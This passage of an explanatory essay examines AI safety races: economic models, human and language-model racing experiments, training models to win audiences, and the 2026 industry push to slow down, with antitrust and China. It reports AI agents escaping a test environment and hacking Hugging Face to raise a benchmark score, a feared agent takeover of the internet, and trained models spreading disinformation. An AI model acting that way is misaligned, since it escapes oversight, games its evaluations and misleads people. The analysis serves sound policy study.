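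In the simplest version of their model, the product brings in revenue equal to its final level of safety, and each company pays the square of the safety it adds. If they split the revenue equally and there is no rule, each adds 0.25, the product reaches 0.5, and each makes a profit of 0.1875. Suppose the government then requires the specialist to deliver a safety level of at least 0.38, which the product already exceeds. The provider can now add no safety at all, because the specialist will have to reach 0.38 by itself and can still make a small profit. The provider's half of the revenue is then 0.19, slightly more than its old profit, and it has no costs.

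| Minimum safety level | Added by provider | Final safety | Provider's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.38 for the specialist | 0 | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| 0.49 for the specialist | 0 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.005 |
| 1 for the specialist | 0.29 | 1 | 0.41 | 0 |
| 0.5 for the provider, 1 for the specialist | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

With an equal split, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 that applies only to the specialist lowers safety. Laufer and colleagues prove that such a range exists for every split that gives both companies a share.

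In the last row, a rule for both companies doubles safety and raises both profits. The companies could not have reached that outcome by promising each other to add 0.5, because a company that adds only 0.25 while the other keeps its promise makes 0.31 instead of 0.25. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this is one reason why developers call for regulation. The strict rule for the specialist alone reaches the same level of safety, but the provider gets the specialist's whole profit, and in practice a specialist in that position might give up.

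The result holds only if buyers pay for safety and the specialist can make up for whatever the provider neglected. If some dangers can only be removed while the general model is being built, no rule for the specialist, however strict, can remove them.

In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) studies one provider that serves several competing firms and finds no such backfiring. In one of his examples, travel agencies use an AI chatbot that might give a customer wrong legal advice about cancelling a booking. Such accidents cost the agency money by damaging its reputation or leading to penalties, and both the agency and the provider can reduce them by paying for more safety training.

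The competing firms generally invest more in safety than would maximize their joint profit. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes sales from its rivals, and it ignores their losses when deciding how much to invest. An agreement among the firms could therefore reduce safety, just as an agreement could reduce sustainability in Schinkel and Spiegel's model.

The provider may invest too little in safety training because it pays for the training before it bargains over fees, so it gets only part of what the training is worth to the agencies it serves. Suppose the training costs $60,000 and saves the agencies $100,000, and the provider can raise its fees by half of the saving. It would earn only $50,000 from the training, so it would not provide it. A subsidy of a little over $10,000 would make the training profitable, while a minimum standard would force the provider to do it at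 a loss.

Tsoy finds that a minimum standard for either side raises safety, though a strict one reduces profits, which could slow the adoption of AI or drive the provider out of the market. He attributes the difference from Laufer and colleagues' results to their simpler treatment of costs, competition and bargaining. The order of events may also matter, because the companies in their model divide the revenue before the provider does its work. The provider can then do less without losing its share, while Tsoy's provider earns a lower fee if its model is worse.

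Both models assume that firms meet whatever standard the government sets, so they leave out the cost of audits and the problem, seen in Gujarat, of who hires the auditor. Tsoy also leaves out catastrophic risks. The accidents he models are small and common enough for a firm to feel their cost, so his results apply better to chatbots than to the disasters in the racing models.

### People playing the race

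Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had people stand in for the companies. They paired participants online for a race of at least five rounds. After the fifth round, every round had a 20% chance of being the last. In each round, choosing Safe moved a player forward one step, while choosing Unsafe moved a player one and a half steps and paid more.

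| | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Player chooses Safe** | 1 | 0.6 |
| **Player chooses Unsafe** | 2.4 | 2 |

The player who had gone furthest won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players got 50 each. But a winner could lose everything, with a probability equal to the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

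If the maximum risk of losing everything is 10%, two players who always choose Unsafe expect about 61 units each over a race of average length, slightly more than the 59 that two Safe players expect. If the maximum is 90%, two Unsafe players expect only 7 each. But a player can still exploit a rival who always plays Safe by choosing Unsafe once in nine rounds, which wins the race with a 10% risk of losing everything and raises the expected payoff from 59 units to 99.

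The 338 people in the main analysis chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted before the experiment that the 90% group would be more careful than the 60% group, and it wasn't. Participants' appetite for risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, didn't predict Unsafe choices either. The researchers added the 10% group after seeing the first results, and about 69% of it came from South Africa, compared with 23% of the 60% group. The gap between 64% and 56% is therefore weak evidence that people respond to risk, and it was not statistically significant in the analyses that adjusted for nationality.

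Players seemed to respond to each other. The odds of a player choosing Unsafe were more than twice as high after the rival just chose Unsafe. This fits the middle zone of Fudenberg and Koh's model, where companies race because they expect their rivals to. But the result came from an exploratory analysis and may not be cause and effect.

The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, players who were further behind chose Unsafe more often, but this effect was only just significant in one analysis and not significant in another. After choosing Unsafe themselves, players who were further behind chose it less often.

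A setback in this game hurts only the player who took the risk, and only if that player wins, so the experiment can't show whether people would hold back to avoid a shared disaster. The players also couldn't talk, make agreements or be penalized, and they had little money at stake.

### Language models playing the race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, worked with the two researchers from the human experiment to give the same game to seven AI language models. Over the first five rounds, some models chose Unsafe more often than the human participants did, and others less often. The table leaves out Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite, whose rate was between those of the other two Gemini models.

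| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| Humans | 56% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% |

Each AI model behaved much more uniformly than people did. When Pham and colleagues sorted the races into eleven patterns of play, people showed all eleven, while 95% of GPT-5-nano's races fell into three. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high. People did not switch in this way, although a model of evolving strategies predicts such a switch, with Unsafe chosen 99%, 98% and 2% of the time as the maximum risk rises.

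Small changes to the instructions affected the models' choices more than the rules did. Telling a model that its company's executive was very willing to take risks, instead of very cautious, raised Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. The results reflect the user's instructions more than any fixed preference for safety in the model.

Some models may also have misunderstood the game. When Pham and colleagues tested a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, it recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but correctly worked out how a round changed the players' positions only 22% of the time. They didn't run this test on the seven models that played the race.

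They also ran races with three, four and five players, which is relevant to Armstrong and colleagues' prediction that more teams make a race more dangerous. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano 84%, 87% and 84%. Neither rate rose steadily, but adding a player also changed the payoffs, so these results don't isolate the effect of the number of players.

### Training models to win an audience

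Competition can also change an AI system through its training. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models, Qwen and Llama, to win customers, votes or attention. A model wrote two sales pitches for the same product, and 20 customers simulated by another AI model picked the one they preferred. El and Zou then trained the model on the winning pitch. In a second version, they also trained it to predict the customers' reasons. They did the same with election messages and with social media posts about news stories.

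The trained models usually beat their untrained versions by a few points. In the second version, Qwen's social media posts won about 57.5% of the comparisons. Although the models were instructed to stay truthful, the share of Qwen's posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%, or from about 17 to 49 of 1,024 posts. One post gave a bombing's death toll as 80, while the source gave it as at least 78.

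Other results were weaker. Llama's sales pitches won about 56% of the comparisons, and real people preferred them at the same rate (520 of 925 choices). The share of its pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 2.3% to 2.6%, which is less than the difference between repeated measurements of the untrained model. Llama's social media disinformation fell from 7.8% to 5.5%. When El and Zou repeated the experiment with a different simulated audience, populist language and misleading sales pitches still became more common on average, but election disinformation didn't, and posts that encouraged unsafe behavior became slightly less common.

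Every version of the experiment includes a rival, so it can't separate the effect of competition from the effect of training a model to please an audience. A monopolist that trained its model to sell more would probably get similar pitches. The simulated customers also couldn't check claims. One trained model described a phone-style case for a sports watch as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material, and a customer who believed it had no reason to prefer the honest pitch. Buyers in the used-car market have the same problem, and training on the choices of such customers doesn't favor honest pitches over false ones they believe. El and Zou acknowledge that real users, who can look things up and punish a false claim, might weaken the effect.

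## The attempt by AI companies to slow down together in 2026

In the racing models, companies can prefer a slower pace and still race, because each expects the others to race. During 2026 the heads of the leading AI companies described their situation in much the same way. When they tried to slow down together, they faced competition law, a government that did not want a slowdown, and the prospect of Chinese rivals catching up.

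### A promise that became an offer

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, promised in 2023 to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. It dropped the promise in February 2026, arguing that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

On 4 June Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. It said this in an essay on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI systems that design and build their own successors. Anthropic thought that a pause by one company would only change which company was in front. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) sets out the conditions. Several well-funded companies in several countries would have to stop on the same terms and be able to check on each other. They would also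 have to agree on what triggers a pause, what ends it and who decides.

This kind of strategy can sustain care in the repeated game. But Anthropic gave up nothing by making the offer in June, because nobody could verify a pause. A company that intended to race regardless could have made the same offer. A few days later, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, asked for something more enforceable. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that he wanted the government to require tests for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control.

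On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman, OpenAI's head, said the break-in had forced the company to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. So a company can stop alone, at least briefly, when the danger comes from its own systems and is publicly known.

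A week later more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools that a slowdown would need, but didn't ask any company to slow down. They cited "intense competitive pressure" as the reason no company could act alone. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, said they wanted the option of slowing down later and did not want a pause (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

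### Four companies agree in public

On 12 September, days after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a public warning about AI, Amodei (2026) called for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its next generation. He also feared that a group of agents as badly behaved as those that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over much of the internet within six to twelve months. He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them, but that an extra year or two of research could now greatly reduce the risk.

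He proposed three steps:

- Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check what it does. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Amodei noted that some forms of this were "legally challenging" and would need government support.
- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

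Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, replied "Dario is right" an hour later. Altman agreed at half past twelve, and Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, wrote that evening that the details needed work but the direction was correct. Altman also said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company.

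Nobody said how much slower development would be or when the slowdown would start. The only concrete commitment was to give evaluators access, which OpenAI said it would also do. That was a sensible place to start, because in Fudenberg and Koh's model secret progress ends a slowdown that would otherwise last.

The White House did not take up the idea. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they didn't, it would prove "this was just another bid for regulatory capture". On 29 September Trump and the companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) says it covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, none of which limits how fast a company develops AI. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day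 of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing.

The accord creates no legally binding rules, according to *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala, 2026). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reported that the White House was considering whether to give it legal force. Until it has legal force, the accord is most like Responsible Care, the chemical industry's code, which outside audits did not noticeably improve.

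### The November proposals

On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, moved from an agreement among companies to a law. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, lists the five rules he wants for companies at or near the frontier:

- They would assess the risks each time they start training a frontier model or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
- The government, or testers it licenses, would test models and could block both releases and training.
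- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies.
- A company would have to wait before using a much more capable model to improve the next one.
- Models whose capabilities had outgrown their safety measures could not go ahead.

The wait would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and an agency could lengthen it. Anthropic adopted a shorter wait on its own. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. It also delayed the main training of its next model from November until at least January, paused general releases of new frontier models until it is better at blocking misuse, and began moving more than 100 additional technical staff to safety and security work. Amodei called these steps experiments, not permanent commitments.

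Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, thinks the 14 days are almost worthless. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) supposes that six more generations of models remain before people lose control of AI. Waiting 14 days for each generation would delay that by 84 days. Waiting 60 to 90 days each time would delay it by 12 to 18 months, roughly the year or two that Amodei said could make a large difference.

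Both figures are upper limits, because a company can keep improving its models during a wait by using older models and human researchers. The difference between them is still a rough measure of how much is lost without a common rule. The head of one company thinks a wait of two or three months is right, but has his own company wait two weeks.

The proposals are still far from being adopted. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reported a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. Democrats' gains in the November elections made the next Congress more supportive of AI rules, but Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, points out that any law will have to get past a president who wants light regulation and can veto it.

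### Whether companies may agree to slow down

Nine days after the September calls, the press reported a lawsuit against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. The suit accuses them of coordinating to slow AI development, possibly at the expense of paying subscribers (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026).

To win, the plaintiffs must show that the companies made an agreement. Companies that decide separately to slow down, even for the same reason, have not made an agreement, and the statement "Dario is right" does not commit SpaceXAI to anything. The companies' best defence is therefore that the September statements were not an agreement, which is also why the statements are a weak means of cooperation.

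Felstead shows that this is a general difficulty. He discusses a scheme proposed by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a safety test, the others stop work on similar models, and all resume once they have dealt with the danger.

| How companies pause | What holds them to it | Risk under antitrust law |
|---|---|---|
| Each decides for itself | Public pressure | Little |
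| Each signs a separate contract with the same auditor | The auditor | Moderate, because one company's failed test still limits another's output |
| They sign an agreement with each other | The agreement | High |

American courts might treat the third form as a limit on output, which they ordinarily condemn without considering its purpose. Even a court that considered the purpose might not accept safety as a justification, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1978 against engineers who argued that price competition was dangerous. The commitment, notice, verification and penalties that make a pause work also help to prove that an agreement exists. Private plaintiffs can claim three times their damages, and state prosecutors can sue even if federal officials choose not to.

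Preventing harm to outsiders is the whole reason for the pause, but it counts for little in this analysis. The buyers of the $2 safeguard paid mostly to protect other people, whereas a disaster on the scale Amodei fears would harm AI subscribers too. A court could therefore count some of the benefit of a pause as a benefit to subscribers, but the plaintiffs would reply that a speculative disaster can't justify a certain loss.

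### Exemption, guidance or neither

Felstead thought the cleanest solution was a law requiring companies to stop when their models cross a set threshold, since obeying a law is not a conspiracy, but he considered it the least likely option in the near term. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026), published earlier that year, describes some smaller changes. Congress could amend an existing law that protects joint research from the harshest antitrust treatment but excludes agreements that restrict output. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could replace the guidelines on cooperation that they withdrew in 2024. Andrew Ferguson, who had become the FTC's chair by March 2026, voted against withdrawing them. Companies can also ask the Justice Department to review a particular plan.

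On 23 July, one senator and one representative from each party introduced a bill that goes further, the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act (S. 5105 and H.R. 9914). According to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, whose writers advised the sponsors and support the bill, it would let companies share information about listed dangers, including AI that helps make biological weapons, AI that people can no longer oversee or switch off, and the theft of American models by China. Companies could also coordinate delays in developing or releasing a model.

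To be protected, a company would have to prove that it acted in good faith and only to reduce one of the listed risks. It would also have to notify the Justice Department before joining a coordinated delay, and the department could go to court to stop a delay that was likely to make those risks worse. If Congress does not pass the bill before the new Congress meets in January 2027, the sponsors will have to introduce it again.

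According to Just Security, guidance from the antitrust agencies would help but not be enough, because it can't stop private or state lawsuits. The publication cites cybersecurity, where the agencies issued a reassuring statement in 2014 but companies remained nervous until Congress passed an exemption in 2015. AI companies are nervous now too. The director of the industry's existing forum for cooperation testified that antitrust concerns had kept its members from even discussing how to counter Chinese firms that copy their models.

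The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, consulted antitrust experts in November, and most opposed an exemption. According to the Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the most common view was that ordinary law is enough to separate honest safety work from collusion, with some guidance to give companies confidence. One expert warned that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another opposed both exemptions and relying on the companies, and wanted the government to regulate AI directly. At least one thought that any explicit coordination needed an exemption or guidance. The Chamber did not say how many experts held each view, and it has a stake in the outcome.

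*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the companies' request for an exemption "a ruse". Cigarette companies made a similar request before the 1971 advertising ban, and the ban may have suited them.

An exemption would let the companies that want to slow down make a binding agreement, but it would not require anyone to join. A developer that stayed out could race while the others held back, and could soon determine how much risk everyone faces. The law that Amodei proposed in November would bind every company near the frontier that American authorities can reach.

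### Whether one company could slow down alone

Altman said that OpenAI did not need a law or an antitrust exemption before dealing with safety, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). A company can work with evaluators and do safety research without either, but the dispute is over how fast companies develop AI.

In the other cases, a company's ability to slow down depends mostly on its margin, but here it depends on its lead. Amodei noted that the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a six-week delay gives up a large part of a lead. Anthropic had money to spare, having reported two profitable quarters in a row before it went public that autumn. Its share price rose about 8% in early trading on the day it announced the delay, but the same announcement included the proposed law, so the rise can't be attributed to the delay alone.

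People who want Anthropic to stop even if its competitors don't use the slogan "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness". They have been arguing with the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote the essay on Moloch and opposes the idea. Häggström holds that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that, whatever its competitors do. The usual objection is that rivals would soon supply what the company withheld. That is probably true of the models, since rivals are only months behind, but stopping could also change what others expect. In an assurance game, a firm that stops visibly and at great cost can persuade its rivals that it means to be careful, and they may then prefer to be careful too, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma they would take its customers. Nobody outside the companies knows which game this is, because it depends on how dangerous each company privately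 thinks the race is.

Amodei believes that one company can improve the others without stopping. He tells new recruits to explain to the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says that those companies nearly always take an interest in a practice after a few such messages. These recruits resemble the workers who accept lower pay to work for a cleaner firm. Their messages should spread practices that employees value and can see, but seem less likely to spread a slowdown, because a company that slows down loses its position.

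Häggström also objects that Anthropic is taking part in the race towards self-improving AI that Amodei warns about. A company in a race weighs the danger against its own prospects, but the people who would suffer from a disaster have not agreed to the risk and get little of the profit. Amodei replies that a careful company at the front makes the whole industry safer, but he admits that being in front also speeds up the race.

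### Whether a slowdown protects the leaders

Olson (2026), in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, reports that Sacks and the investor Bill Gurley think a slowdown arranged by the leading companies would lock in their lead. Another investor, Gavin Baker, thinks Amodei is sincere but says the proposals would help his business in the long run. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial racing makes the dangers worse, but objects to letting the company that is winning the race decide how it is run while preparing to sell shares.

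A rule can end a dangerous race and also protect the companies leading it. Amodei's rules apply only to companies near the frontier, so they would not impose costs on small firms that are far behind, and Anthropic would be among the first to face them. But a company catching up would meet the same limits just as it drew level, which would hold it back from overtaking.

The choice of evaluators matters for the same reason. Amodei suggested METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Olson reports that sceptics point to a long list of financial and personal ties between METR and Anthropic. The auditors in Gujarat had such ties to the factories they checked. Amodei's November plan partly addresses this worry because the government would test the models or license the testers, so rivals could trust the results without trusting Anthropic.

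### China and open models

No American rule binds Chinese developers, and Amodei accepts that this limits what American companies can do. He wrote in September that if American companies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects will pull ahead. He puts the lead at six to twelve months at most, while the director of the industry forum testified that it had shrunk from 12–18 months to 4–6 months.

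If each proposed wait of 60 to 90 days delayed American companies by its full length while Chinese developers carried on, two or three waits would use up a lead of four to six months. Six generations of waiting might then bring 12 to 18 months of delay, which is longer than even Amodei's own estimate of the lead.

The objection is weaker if Chinese developers depend on the American models they are trying to match. American companies accuse them of distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. A White House official said that the Chinese company Moonshot AI had used this method on Anthropic's Fable model. To the extent that Chinese developers rely on copying, they slow down when the American companies do, especially if those companies also limit who can use their newest models. But several American companies are developing similar models, and access to any one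 of them may be enough to make a copy, so the companies would have to limit access together.

Many of the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, are Chinese, and American companies use them to save money. The models' safeguards are easy to remove, and no evaluator inside an American company can check what people do with them. Olson expects that bringing AI under control could lead to restrictions on Chinese models, which many American businesses would resist. Such restrictions would also shield Anthropic and OpenAI from cheaper competition, which would strengthen the charge that the plan protects incumbents.

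The remaining way to bring in China is an agreement between governments. Amodei thinks the easiest agreement would ban a few clearly dangerous uses, such as helping to make biological weapons. Agreeing to test models before release would be harder, and agreeing to limit the speed of AI self-improvement harder still. He compares that limit to the Cold War treaties that capped missiles and left each side able to deter the other. During a Chinese state visit in September, the White House took steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, though this would not let either government check how fast the other is developing AI.
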